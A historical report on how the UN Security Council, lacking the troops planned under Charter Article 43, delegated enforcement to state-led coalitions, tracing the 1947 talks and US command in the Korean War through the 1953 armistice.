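# Security Council Authorization of National Coalitions in Place of a UN Army

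## What the UN Charter planned and why the Council had no troops

The Security Council is the organ of the United Nations (UN) with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can decide that a situation calls for military force, but it has no soldiers of its own, so it gives states permission to fight, and those states keep command of their troops. The Council first did this in Korea in 1950, where the United States took command under Resolution 84. In 1990, Resolution 678 permitted states to use force against Iraq, and the practice continues in the forces for Haiti and Gaza in 2026. An international agreement on artificial intelligence, as some have proposed, would raise a similar problem, because someone would have to enforce it.

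In this report, an authorization is a Council decision permitting states to use force that the UN Charter would otherwise forbid. Delegated enforcement is military action that the Council decides on but states carry out and command. A coalition is a group of states that volunteer forces for one operation, under a lead state or an existing alliance.

Under the United Nations Charter, which delegates signed at San Francisco on 26 June 1945, member states were to promise forces to the Security Council in advance, and a committee of senior officers was to direct them. The states never concluded the agreements that would have supplied those forces.

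### The Charter's rules on force

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 24, UN members agree that the Council acts on their behalf in matters of peace and security, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions.

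Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans members from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The two exceptions that matter here are action by the Security Council under Chapter VII and self-defence.

Before the Council can act under Chapter VII, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then make recommendations, which states are free to ignore, or decide on measures, which bind them. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as economic sanctions. Under Article 42 the Council may take military action by air, sea or land if it considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it need not try sanctions first.

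Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, all members undertake to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Security Council "on its call and in accordance with a special ...". Each agreement would set the number and type of forces, their readiness and their general location. The Council was to start negotiations "as soon as possible", and each state would then ratify its agreement under its own constitution. The duty to supply troops therefore depended on agreements that nobody had yet written. Without them, the Council can authorize a state to use force but has no troops to call up.

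Article 44 gave limited protection to states that might have to send soldiers without having a seat on the Council. Once the Council had decided to use force, it had to invite such a state to join in decisions about how to use that state's troops, but not those of other states. In *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, Levin (2024) reads this as a right to vote, though one that did not extend to the decision to use force.

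Under Articles 46 and 47, the Council would make its military plans with the help of a Military Staff Committee, consisting of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives. The Committee would have "strategic direction" of the forces under the Council. The drafters postponed deciding who would command the forces in the field, writing that questions of command "shall be worked out subsequently".

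Article 48 lets the Council decide whether all members or only some must carry out its decisions. Levin considers Articles 42 and 48 together a sufficient basis for authorizing a coalition without an Article 43 agreement, though lawyers dispute which article supports the practice.

Under Article 51, a state that suffers an armed attack may defend itself without the Council's permission, and other states may help it, until the Council has taken "measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". They must immediately report what they do to the Council. Levin points out that a Council with troops on call, as originally planned, could take such measures more often and, as a side effect, would more often end the right of self-defence.

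The drafters foresaw a gap before the agreements came into force and intended Article 106 to fill it. Until then, the five permanent members would consult one another, and other members as needed, with a view to joint action on behalf of the organization. The United Nations classes this among the Charter's transitional arrangements, which were to last until the Council could begin to exercise its responsibilities under Article 42. The article has no expiry date, and the agreements that would have ended the transition were never concluded. But joint action requires the five to agree, so Article 106 provided no way to act when they disagreed.

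### How the veto works

Under Article 27(3), a Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A resolution therefore fails if one permanent member votes against it, even if the other fourteen members vote in favour. The article has no express rule for a permanent member that chooses to abstain, but in practice the Council does not count an abstention as a veto. Before an amendment came into force in August 1965, the Council had eleven members and the threshold was seven votes.

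A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. No such rule applies to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto military action against itself or against a state it wants to protect. It can also veto a resolution to change or end an operation already under way. Any of the five permanent members can block reform, because Article 108 requires all of them to ratify a Charter amendment before it takes effect.

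*Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the independent research organization Security Council Report, found that the Council needs Chapter VII powers to authorize force but need not cite the chapter by name. The Council never cited it in its early years. Later drafters came to favour three signals of a binding decision: an express finding under Article 39, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides". A resolution with all three may still contain paragraphs that only urge or request, and these are not binding.

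### The failure of 1947

On 16 February 1946, the Council gave the Military Staff Committee its first task, which was to study Article 43 from a military point of view. Little happened until the General Assembly pressed for speed that December. The Council then set a deadline, and on 30 April 1947 the Committee delivered 41 draft articles of general principles, 25 of which its members had agreed on.

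The United Nations' *Article 43*, part of its record of Charter practice, reproduces the agreed articles, which give a fair picture of what a UN force would have looked like. The permanent members would at first contribute most of the troops. Only the Council could call on the forces, and only for as long as the task required. Once called, the contingents would pass from national command to the Council's control, with the Committee responsible for strategy. Each contingent would still keep its own national commander and military discipline, and the commander could communicate directly with his government "on all matters".

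So even the full scheme would not have produced an army recruited by the UN and loyal to it alone. "The United Nations is not a world government", the United States delegate, Herschel Johnson, said when the Council opened its debate on 4 June 1947, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 43, 138th meeting* (1947). He said it therefore could not have a standing force in the way a nation does. Johnson also ruled out a return to the system of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which had relied on each state to act individually. National contingents promised in advance were the middle course. Johnson said the military part of Chapter VII would "remain inoperative" until the agreements were in force. None was in place when the Council backed a war in Korea three years later.

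The talks broke down over draft article 11, which covered what each permanent member should contribute. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted "comparable" contributions, which would be similar in overall strength but could differ greatly in their mix of land, sea and air forces. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in strength and composition unless the Council specially decided to allow an exception.

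*The Security Council*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47, prints in full the arguments over whether the five permanent members should contribute identical forces. The Soviet delegation argued that they should, because the five had equal status and equal responsibility. If one state supplied most of the aircraft and another most of the infantry, some would gain an advantage over the rest. The delegation also thought equal contributions were practicable because the total force would not be very large. The United States replied that matching every component would limit each one to what the weakest contributor could supply, so an effective force would need so many exceptions that they would become the rule. France called identical contributions utopian. China accepted equality as an ideal but thought an effective force mattered more.

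The dispute over numbers reflected a worry about where the troops would be stationed and for how long. The Soviet Union wanted contingents kept at home when not in use, and withdrawn within thirty to ninety days of finishing a task unless the Council decided otherwise. The other four permanent members preferred to let the Council set the withdrawal date case by case. The United States also wanted members to provide bases around the world. According to Levin, the Soviet Union feared that overseas deployments would help its rivals encircle it.

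The Council provisionally adopted agreed articles, failed to settle article 11, and adjourned the discussion on 15 July 1947. The Committee kept trying to reconcile the five powers' estimates of the force's size. Its chairman, Vasiliev (1948), told the Council in *Letter dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman of the Military Staff* that the Committee could make no further progress until the Council resolved the disagreements of 1947, which the Council never did.

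Levin attributes the deadlock mainly to the Cold War, but notes the historian Jonathan Soffer's rival explanation that governments did not want to give up control of their own armed forces. The draft articles fit the Cold War explanation fairly well, since the Soviet delegation stood alone against the other four on eleven of the sixteen disputed articles. Later events fit it less well. In the 1990s Russia became the permanent member keenest on reviving Article 43, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed negotiating the agreements, but the United States and the United Kingdom gave no public support. East–West rivalry can therefore explain why the talks stopped, but not, by itself, why nobody restarted them once it had eased.

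The provisions remain in the Charter, and Levin provisionally concludes that they are still legally in force. Levin also thinks the Council could open negotiations by a procedural vote, which no permanent member could veto. The Military Staff Committee still meets, and did so 33 times in 2023, but it acts as an informal adviser and has never directed a force.

### Three kinds of force

People use "UN force" loosely for arrangements that differ in who gives the orders.

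Articles 43 to 47 of the UN Charter provide for a force under Security Council command, but it has never existed. Member states would promise contingents in advance, the Military Staff Committee would set strategy, and the Council would decide when an operation started and ended.

A UN peacekeeping force consists of troops that governments lend voluntarily, mission by mission. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General, manages the military side, a role the Charter did not foresee. Peacekeepers generally deploy with the consent of the parties and do not take the offensive. The General Assembly authorized the first such force during the Suez Crisis of 1956. Since no article of the Charter mentions peacekeeping, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld placed it in an imaginary "Chapter Six and a Half", between peaceful settlement and enforcement. Eleven missions were active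 in mid-2024.

When the Council authorizes a coalition, the participating states or regional organizations keep command. The Council usually authorizes whichever members notify the Secretary-General that they will join. Contributors without a Council seat get no vote on how their troops are used, so they lack the safeguard in Article 44. Levin counts only three such operations mounted to enforce the Council's will, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. This narrow count leaves out coalitions such as the one the Council authorized for Haiti in 2023.

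Coalitions differ from peacekeepers in who commands them. The troops in Korea carried the UN flag, but they were a coalition because they served under an American commander. The amount of force does not distinguish the two, because the Council can give either of them Chapter VII authority to fight.

### Control, accountability and dominance

Three questions apply to every case of delegated enforcement, and the answers need not match.

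Control of a military operation includes setting its aims, commanding the troops and deciding when to stop. Different parties can hold these powers. The Council may write the aim into a resolution while a lead state plans the campaign, and a single veto may prevent the Council from ending an operation it began. Under the 1947 draft, the Council would have kept the power to set the aims and decide when to stop, but commanders could have communicated directly with their own governments, which would have left each government some control over its troops.

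Accountability includes both reporting and responsibility for wrongs such as the unlawful killing of civilians. The Charter requires the Council to report to the General Assembly and states acting in self-defence to report to the Council. Article 54 requires that the Council be kept informed of what regional organizations do for peace and security. No equivalent article covers a group of individual states acting with the Council's permission, so the Council has to write any reporting duty into the resolution authorizing them. The Charter also has no rule on who compensates the victims of an authorized operation.

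Dominance here means that the interests of one state, or a few allies, decide whether and how force is used, so that they can use the Council's permission for ends that the rest did not accept. A large contribution of troops from a powerful state does not prove dominance. The founders expected such contributions from the great powers, and gave five states the veto, the seats on the Military Staff Committee and the interim role under Article 106. France argued in 1947 that those five would always supply the greater part of the forces. But the plan was for the great powers to act jointly, so that each could check the others on strategy as well as on the decision to fight. Dominance also shows in the wars the Council leaves alone, when no state strong enough to lead a coalition has its own reason to intervene.

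## How the Council handed the Korean War to a United States command, June to July 1950

Japan ruled Korea until 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union divided it into two occupation zones at the 38th parallel. By 1950 both had withdrawn their troops and left rival governments behind. The General Assembly recognized only the southern one, the Republic of Korea, under President Syngman Rhee. Kim Il-sung led the North. Soviet advisers had trained his army, which had about 150,000 soldiers against some 100,000 in the South, according to *The Korean War* by the international lawyer Nigel White.

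### From the invasion to Resolution 83

North Korean forces crossed the 38th parallel early on Sunday 25 June, when it was still Saturday afternoon in Washington. UN observers in Korea reported that the evidence pointed to a planned attack. The US Army history on Korean War Online dates two captured North Korean attack orders to 22 June, although Communist governments later claimed that the South had invaded first.

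At 3 a.m. on 25 June, New York time, the American diplomat Ernest Gross telephoned Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, and asked for an immediate meeting of the Council. The request, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the call, described North Korea's attack as a breach of the peace and an act of aggression. The Council met at 2 p.m. and adopted Resolution 82 shortly before six, by nine votes to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining and the Soviet Union absent. The resolution found a breach of the peace but did not use the word "aggression". It told North Korea to stop fighting and withdraw to the 38th parallel, and called on all UN members to "render every assistance" in carrying out the resolution.

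The Soviet Union had boycotted the Council since January because the Nationalist government still held China's seat after losing the civil war to the Communists and retreating to Taiwan. Had the Soviet delegate attended, he would very probably have vetoed the resolutions on Korea. After the Soviet Union returned, it vetoed a draft calling on Chinese forces to leave Korea.

President Harry Truman met his advisers that evening at Blair House, where he was living. According to the minutes in the U.S. State Department's *Korean Situation* (1950), he ordered supplies and a survey group to Korea and ships to Japan. He also allowed aircraft covering the evacuation of Seoul to destroy North Korean tanks if necessary. He would wait to do more until North Korea had flouted the UN's order, and he stressed that the United States was working "entirely for the United Nations". General Omar Bradley, chairman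 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended acting "under the guise of aid to the United Nations". The minutes are a summary, so "guise" may be the note-taker's word.

Truman waited until nine the next evening, when he approved Secretary of State Dean Acheson's proposal to lift all restrictions on naval and air support for the South Korean army. American forces were not to cross the 38th parallel, to which Truman added "not yet". An official then read out the draft of Resolution 83, which the Council was to consider the following afternoon. Dean Rusk of the State Department warned that the Soviet delegate might return and veto it, in which case the United States would still claim to be acting in support of the Charter.

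Truman agreed. The U.S. State Department's minutes for 26 June, also titled *Korean Situation* (1950), add that he "rather wished they would veto" and wanted to "lay a base for our action in Formosa", meaning Taiwan. He had just ordered the navy to prevent any attack on the island, an order that neither resolution covered. The next morning he told congressional leaders that Korea was a UN action but Taiwan an American one, according to the U.S. State Department's *Notes on Meeting in Cabinet Room at the White House* (1950). He announced both actions in the same statement.

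That statement came out around noon on 27 June. The Council met at three and adopted Resolution 83 by seven votes to one, with Yugoslavia against. India and Egypt did not take part, though India later gave its support. The Council recommended that members give South Korea whatever help it needed to repel the attack and "to restore international peace and security in the area" (UN Security Council, 1950).

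Truman had therefore given the order at least eighteen hours before the Council recommended military help, and had announced it at least three hours before. The Soviet delegate made this point to the Council later that summer, calling the resolution a cover for American aggression. Lie answered that the United States had acted "within the spirit" of Resolution 82, which asked for every assistance but did not mention force. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, relied on collective self-defence for the first days and on Resolution 83 after that. Truman had not made the intervention depend on the Council's approval, and American officials had planned to go ahead even after a veto, but the approval helped the United States win allies and defend its intervention.

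Allies began joining an American operation before the Council had considered who should command it. On 28 June, the day Seoul fell, Britain placed its warships that were in Japanese waters at the disposal of the United States, and they reported to an American admiral. Truman ordered a naval blockade of the Korean coast on 30 June. In ordering the navy to carry it out, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) cited the Council's request for support, although the Council had not mentioned a blockade. The United States also notified Lie that it was sending ground troops. The North Koreans overwhelmed those troops in their first major engagement, on 5 July.

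### Lie's committee

On 3 July Lie sent the American, British and French delegations a draft resolution to organize this help. The United States would direct the forces, assisted by a "Committee on Coordination of Assistance for Korea". The committee would coordinate offers of help, encourage states to keep contributing and receive reports from the field commander. Lie later wrote that he had also wanted the committee to promote UN "supervision of the military security action". His draft did not state how much control the committee would have, according to *A New Confidence*, a chapter of the Army history on Korean War Online.

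Acheson sent instructions the next day in a secret telegram, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Mission at the United Nations* (1950). He much preferred a draft of six paragraphs with no committee. If pressure for a committee became strong, the mission could offer two more paragraphs to "stave off less desirable proposals". Lie had suggested the United States, Britain, France, India and Norway as members. Acheson wanted to replace Norway with a Latin American state, preferably Cuba. He had no objection to Lie serving as the committee's rapporteur. A colleague explained that this suggestion was meant to keep the work away from Konstantin Zinchenko, the Soviet official who ran Council affairs in the Secretariat.

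The Joint Chiefs put their objections in writing on 5 July. They thought a UN committee between the American government and the field commander would cause serious operational difficulties. They opposed it because it might try to control the fighting, even if it never did. If a committee was politically unavoidable, they wanted its powers defined so narrowly that it could never become a UN headquarters. They also wanted no direct dealings between the commander and the UN, arguing that a general with a local view of the war might otherwise bypass his own government and accept or reject other countries' troops himself.

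The chiefs had some reason to worry, since Lie had not defined the committee's control and the army was in retreat. But they had also described a remedy, which was to limit the committee's powers in writing, and Acheson already had a text for a committee. The United States still rejected Lie's idea, which Britain, France and Norway apparently liked, according to the military history *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*.

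Lie considered this a missed chance to prevent one state from dominating the operation. He may have expected too much of the committee, which would have coordinated offers of assistance and read reports while Americans did most of the fighting not done by the South Korean army. But it would have given the Council a permanent place to question the command. The Soviet Union was not on Lie's list of members, and once the committee existed, the Soviets could not have abolished it without the agreement of the Western permanent members.

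### Resolution 84, clause by clause

Truman read and approved the American draft on 6 July, according to a note in the Truman Library's *Meeting with the President* (1950). Acheson wanted a friendly state to introduce it because the text gave the United States a privileged position, and Britain and France did so the next day. The Americans had secured seven votes beforehand, the number required in the then eleven-member Council. The resolution passed by seven votes to none, with Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstaining and the Soviet Union still absent.

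In the preamble to *Security Council resolution 84 (1950)*, the Council repeats its finding of a breach of the peace and its recommendation of 27 June. In paragraphs 1 and 2, it welcomes the support states have given and notes their offers of help.

Paragraph 3 of Resolution 84 "recommends" that members providing forces make them available to "a unified command under the United States of America". The Council did not require any state to send troops or to put the troops it sent under that command. The British delegate, Gladwyn Jebb, explained the wording in the debate (UN Security Council, *476th Meeting*, 1950). He said that if the Article 43 agreements had existed, the Council would no doubt have acted under Article 42, but without them it could only make recommendations under Article 39. Jebb concluded that neither the UN nor the Council could appoint a commander, and that the Council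 could only recommend that one of its members do so.

Paragraph 4 "requests the United States to designate the commander". The Council kept no right to approve or dismiss the commander.

The word "authorizes" appears only in paragraph 5, which lets the unified command fly the UN flag "at its discretion" in operations against North Korean forces, alongside the flags of the participating nations. Jebb called this a novel proposal, meant to show that the states were acting under a higher law than narrow national interest. The flag gave no UN official authority over the troops.

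In paragraph 6, the Council asked the United States for reports "as appropriate". It did not say how often to report or what to include, so the United States could largely decide for itself.

The resolution has no end date. Its only war aims are those of Resolution 83, and governments could disagree about what restoring peace and security "in the area" requires. The Council reserved no power to approve plans, limit the fighting or order a ceasefire. The resolution gives contributing states no formal share in decisions and the Military Staff Committee no role.

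Haste partly explains this. Jebb apologized for the short notice and for late changes that some delegates had not seen. Jean Chauvel of France defended the simple text by arguing that facts soon overtake detailed statements made at the start of an undertaking. That would explain the loose reporting clause and the vague aims, and it may also explain the missing end date, which no delegate raised before the vote. The delegates knew that the war might last, because the Council's president, Arne Sunde of Norway, had opened the meeting by calling it "a pitched battle of unforeseeable duration".

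The command arrangement was deliberate. American officials had put it in their draft at least three days before the vote, and had considered adding a committee but decided against it. Jebb told the Council that it did not need further machinery for the time being, and that its function under Article 39 was "not an operative one". But even when the Council can only recommend, it can set up a committee to receive reports, because Article 29 of the Charter allows it to create subsidiary bodies. The State Department had drafted paragraphs for such a committee.

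### MacArthur and the reports

On 8 July Truman named General Douglas MacArthur, who already led the American forces in the Far East and the occupation of Japan, as commander. In a statement reproduced by the Truman Library (1950), Truman directed him to use the UN flag, a choice the Council had left to the command the day before. On 12 July Washington instructed MacArthur to avoid any appearance of unilateral American action, to emphasize repeatedly that he was supporting the Council, and to mention other countries' forces in his communiqués whenever this was justified.

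South Korea was not a UN member, so Resolution 84's recommendation to "Members" did not cover its army, which had fought alone on the ground until American troops arrived. In a letter of 14 July, Rhee placed the army under MacArthur's command for as long as the present hostilities continued, a loose time limit that Resolution 84 lacked.

MacArthur formally established the UN Command in Tokyo on 24 July. With few exceptions, its staff were the officers of his existing American headquarters, doing the same jobs under a second title. According to a legal memorandum in the Ford Library (1972), the United States established the command, acting under Resolution 84.

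The Americans also settled the details of reporting that the Council had left open. The State Department proposed weekly reports, to keep reminding the world that the United States was fighting for the UN. It also wanted to report the blockade, which it thought lawful, to remove any doubt about its legality. The Joint Chiefs decided on a report every two weeks. MacArthur would send each report to them, and it would pass through the Defense and State Departments before the American delegation gave it to the Council. According to Korean War Online, the chiefs promised to consult MacArthur if they had to alter a report for political reasons. The American government could therefore edit the reports, which were the Council's main formal check on the command, before the Council received them.

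### The Soviet objection

In a cable of 29 June, the Soviet Union told Lie that Resolution 83 had no legal force. The cable said the resolution had received only six valid votes, because the seventh came from the Nationalist Chinese delegate. It also argued that two permanent members, the Soviet Union and China, had been absent, although the Charter required the concurring votes of all five. The Soviet Union later made the same objection to all three resolutions and added that the UN was interfering in a civil war.

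The same seven states, including Nationalist China, carried Resolutions 83 and 84, and each would have fallen one vote short without China's vote. Resolution 82 would still have passed with eight votes.

The Cuban delegate replied on 7 July that the Council did not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, and that the Soviet Union had accepted this many times. The UN's Legal Department advised Lie that absence counted as abstention and that the Council decided who held China's seat. It also advised that Korea had been an international concern for years, and that the Charter's ban on intervening in domestic affairs did not apply to enforcement.

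The Legal Department had a strong case that a permanent member's absence did not count as a veto. Absence is not quite the same as abstention, since a member that abstains has chosen to let a decision pass, whereas the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and rejected its decisions. But Article 28 of the Charter requires every Council member to be represented at all times, and if absence counted as a veto, one permanent member could stop the Council from acting by staying away. The Council had also adopted two resolutions that spring with only ten members voting, as a United Nations table of its meetings shows. The department's answer on China was procedurally sound, but it meant that the resolutions depended on the vote of a government that no longer ruled mainland China.

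On 27 July the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, told Lie that he would take his turn as president of the Council in August. From that month the Soviet Union could veto any new decision on Korea, but it could not cancel Resolution 84, because the United States, Britain or France could veto the attempt. This power to block the ending of an open-ended authorization is called a reverse veto.

Jebb and Chauvel had expected the Council to take further steps as events required. Before Malik returned, it adopted only one more resolution on Korea, on 31 July, which also made the unified command responsible for determining what relief Korean civilians needed. Once he was back, the Council could fill the gaps in Resolution 84 only if the United States and the Soviet Union agreed.

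## Who controlled the UN Command in Korea, 1950 to today

The Council was deadlocked from August 1950, so American officials decided what Resolution 84 had left open. Allied governments and the General Assembly could pressure Washington but could not give MacArthur orders.

### The chain of command

Orders went from Truman through the Secretary of Defense to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who sent them to MacArthur in Tokyo. Americans headed his ground, naval and air forces, and the allied contingents fought inside American formations. Trygve Lie's liaison officer at the headquarters had no say in operations. In testimony to the United States Senate quoted in *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, MacArthur called his dealings with the UN "largely nominal".

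By White's count, the Council received 59 reports during the war. The second, in August 1950, praised the "splendid cooperation" between the contingents and stressed the operation's international character, while identifying the main combat forces as American and South Korean. According to *Le Operazioni Interforze*, the United States used the reports to provide information, not to seek political guidance.

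The Council decided very little after July 1950. In November it invited Communist China to send a representative, and on 31 January 1951 it unanimously removed Korea from its agenda. Britain had proposed the removal because Article 12 of the Charter bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. The United States continued to send reports to the Council after the removal.

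The Assembly took over the political side. In its Uniting for Peace resolution of 3 November 1950, it declared that when a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly may recommend collective measures, including force against a breach of the peace or aggression. The resolution gave the Assembly no power over the command.

Fifteen countries besides the United States and South Korea sent combat units. White gives the American and South Korean shares of the forces in December 1951, and the other fifteen countries supplied the rest.

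| Contributor | Ground forces | Naval forces | Air forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.32% | 85.89% | 93.38% |
| South Korea | 40.10% | 7.45% | 5.65% |
| The other fifteen together | 9.58% | 6.66% | 0.97% |

Britain had the largest contingent after the United States and South Korea, with about 14,000 troops in Korea at the end of the war. Canada had about 6,000 and Turkey over 5,000, while Luxembourg sent a platoon. The State Department held regular briefings in Washington for the contributors' ambassadors, who could ask questions and object but had no vote. South Korea supplied two-fifths of the ground troops but had even less say, because Rhee had handed over command of his army.

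These shares make American command unsurprising, but they are not enough to show who controlled the war. A government with one brigade in the field could still influence American decisions if Washington wanted its vote in the General Assembly or feared its public withdrawal.

### Crossing the 38th parallel

On 15 September 1950 MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines. The troops easily defeated the weak and stunned defenders, according to Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, and within two weeks the North Korean army was in retreat. MacArthur's forces could now stop at the 38th parallel or invade the North, and the Council's war aims were vague enough to support either.

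Truman had already approved a policy paper on 11 September that allowed operations in the North, provided that neither Soviet nor Chinese forces had entered it or threatened to. On 27 September the Joint Chiefs gave MacArthur authority to cross into the North. South Korean troops crossed on 1 October. The Assembly voted on 7 October, and American troops crossed in strength two days later.

The United States went to the Assembly because the Soviet Union would probably have vetoed any such text in the Council. Britain introduced the draft, which the Assembly adopted as Resolution 376(V) by 47 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions. It recommended "all appropriate steps" to ensure stable conditions throughout Korea, elections for a single government, and that UN forces stay in any part of the country only as long as those aims required. The resolution did not mention the 38th parallel. Ernest Bevin,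 the British foreign secretary, acknowledged that troops might enter the North and argued that the text "very carefully defines their functions there". According to Korean War Online, the Joint Chiefs had meanwhile sent MacArthur the draft and told him that the American government considered it to support operations north of the parallel.

Truman decided to send troops north, and the Assembly endorsed the decision afterwards. White sees little doubt that the troops would have gone without Resolution 376(V), and MacArthur's orders came ten days before the vote, which supports that view. But White also notes that the Americans sought the Assembly's backing when they could have relied on the wording of Resolution 83. They evidently valued allied votes even when they did not think they needed permission. India, which had passed on a Chinese warning that Beijing would intervene if American troops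 crossed the 38th parallel, abstained but did not change the outcome.

Washington had only loose control over its commander that autumn. Under the September orders, non-Korean troops were to stay away from the Chinese and Soviet borders as a matter of policy. On 24 October MacArthur told his generals to advance with all their forces, which Korean War Online notes conflicted with those orders. The Joint Chiefs questioned the move but let it stand. In November Bevin suggested stopping short of the border and leaving a demilitarized strip in the far north. MacArthur objected, and on 24 November he launched an offensive towards the border.

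By then China had a large force in Korea. According to Korean War Online, about 80,000 Chinese troops crossed the Yalu River on the Chinese border between 14 October and 1 November. In late November, Chinese forces attacked and drove the UN Command back south of the 38th parallel.

The Assembly never repealed Resolution 376(V), but by the spring of 1951 the American government had given up unifying Korea by force and wanted an armistice near the 38th parallel. Allied opinion mattered more at this stage. According to Korean War Online, Acheson asked George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, in February to consider limiting MacArthur's next advance because some UN members were uneasy about re-entering the North. When the troops crossed the parallel again, they stopped at a defensible line a short way beyond it. Since Washington had its own reasons to avoid a larger war with China, it is hard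 to say how much the allies influenced this outcome.

### Keeping the war inside Korea

Early in November 1950, MacArthur ordered his bombers to destroy the bridges over the Yalu. The Joint Chiefs stopped the raid shortly before take-off, partly because the United States had promised to consult Britain before doing anything that might affect Manchuria, the Chinese region across the river. MacArthur protested strongly, and only a few days later Truman allowed him to bomb the Korean ends of the bridges.

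The allies had more success over "hot pursuit". Soviet-built jets based in Manchuria were attacking American aircraft over Korea and escaping back across the border, where American pilots were not allowed to follow. Truman's senior advisers favoured letting pilots chase them into Chinese airspace for a few minutes' flying time. In mid-November the State Department asked several allied governments for their views. They objected that it could bring a wider war, and the United States dropped the plan. Some American pilots later crossed the border without official permission. Allied objections changed American policy more plainly here than in any other decision of the war, though the measure was small and the Americans had chosen to consult their allies.

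On 30 November, with the Chinese offensive under way, Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb had always been under active consideration. He also seemed to suggest that the field commander would decide when to use it. The White House said the same day that only the president could authorize the bomb and that he had not done so. Attlee flew to Washington for talks with Truman from 4 to 8 December.

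Truman told Attlee privately that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain. His advisers objected to any such limit on the president's powers, and in the final communiqué Truman said only that he hoped the bomb would never be needed and wished to keep the prime minister informed. Attlee also failed to win concessions for Beijing over Taiwan or China's seat at the UN, but the two governments agreed to seek a negotiated end to the fighting. The United States never used the bomb in Korea, but Truman had given no order to use it, so nobody can show that Attlee prevented its use.

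The United States needed its allies' votes in the General Assembly, which gave them bargaining power. On 1 February 1951 the Assembly voted 44 to 7 to find that China had engaged in aggression. The United States wanted sanctions to follow promptly, but Britain, Canada and others persuaded it to accept wording that let the Assembly delay sanctions while mediators tried to arrange a ceasefire. The mediators failed, and the Assembly recommended an arms embargo in May.

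### The dismissal of MacArthur

In March 1951 Truman was preparing a public offer of talks and had shown the draft to the other governments with troops in Korea. On 24 March, before Truman could issue it, MacArthur publicly taunted China about its military weakness, hinted at attacks on its territory and offered to meet the enemy commander. Truman had to shelve his proposal. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read out a letter in which MacArthur criticized the policy of limited war, and on 11 April Truman dismissed MacArthur. General Matthew Ridgway took over all of MacArthur's posts, including the UN Command.

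Allied governments had worried about MacArthur for months and were relieved when Truman dismissed him. Their complaints added to the case against him, but Truman acted mainly because MacArthur was publicly opposing his policy. Truman made the decision with his American advisers, and neither the Security Council nor the contributing countries had a vote.

The allies still had no share in planning after the change of general. In June 1952 American aircraft bombed the Suiho dam on the Yalu and other North Korean power stations. The United States had not told Britain in advance, although the British defence minister had been visiting Korea only days earlier. After an outcry in the House of Commons, the United States accepted a British officer as a deputy chief of staff at the UN Command's headquarters, but this gave Britain no power to stop an attack.

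### Prisoners and the armistice

Armistice talks opened in July 1951. The UN Command's negotiators were military officers who took instructions from Washington. In a directive from that summer, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs allowed Ridgway to keep harassing the enemy, even with guerrilla operations and limited landings behind the lines. They referred him to their earlier telegrams for their views on armistice terms.

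By the spring of 1952 the main obstacle to an armistice was the return of prisoners. The Geneva Convention of 1949 required the parties to release and repatriate prisoners without delay once hostilities ended, and China and North Korea wanted all of theirs back. Truman refused to force prisoners to return. The American position had a humanitarian basis, since some prisoners had good reason to fear going home, but the United States would also gain a propaganda victory if large numbers refused communist rule. When the UN Command questioned its prisoners that April, only about 70,000 of more than 130,000 appeared willing to return. The Communist side rejected the figure, and the talks stalled while the fighting went on.

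Truman made this decision, and the allies accepted it, some of them uneasily. Their influence was on the terms for ending the war. In the autumn of 1952, India proposed that a commission of neutral states take charge of prisoners who did not want to return. Acheson disliked the first version, but Britain and Canada supported it. After some amendments the United States voted for it too, and the Assembly adopted the resolution on 3 December. China and North Korea rejected it at the time.

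The talks resumed in the spring of 1953, after Stalin's death. In May the UN Command proposed terms much harder than the Indian plan. It would release the Koreans who refused repatriation once the armistice took effect. The allies objected strongly, and within two weeks Washington returned to something close to the Assembly's text. The two sides reached agreement on the prisoner issue on 8 June, and more than 22,000 prisoners who had refused repatriation to China or North Korea later passed into the custody of a neutral commission chaired by India.

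This is probably the strongest case of the allies restraining the United States, because it affected the terms on which the war ended. The United States kept voluntary repatriation, but the allies persuaded it to accept a particular way of carrying out the policy, after more than a year in which their own soldiers had continued to fight.

South Korea nearly wrecked the settlement. Rhee opposed any armistice that left the country divided, and on 18 June he had his guards free about 27,000 North Korean prisoners who did not want to go home. The United States offered him a defence treaty and economic aid in return for a promise not to obstruct the armistice. This was more than most allies with UN seats got from Washington, although South Korea had no formal say in the war.

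On 27 July 1953 General Mark Clark, Ridgway's successor, signed the armistice as head of the UN Command. Kim Il-sung signed for the North Korean army and Peng Dehuai for the Chinese People's Volunteers, the name under which China's troops fought. Rhee did not sign. The Council had not voted on the terms, and the Assembly approved the agreement a month later. The sixteen countries that had sent troops under Resolution 84 jointly declared that they would resist any new attack and might not be able to confine the fighting to Korea.

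The allies had the most influence when Washington consulted them before acting or wanted their votes, and when they objected together to widening the war. Their advice mattered much less once the United States had decided on a course, as in October 1950, and they had no influence over plans they did not know about. The Security Council changed none of these decisions. The United States therefore controlled the command, but diplomacy with its allies limited that control in ways that the resolution creating the command did not.

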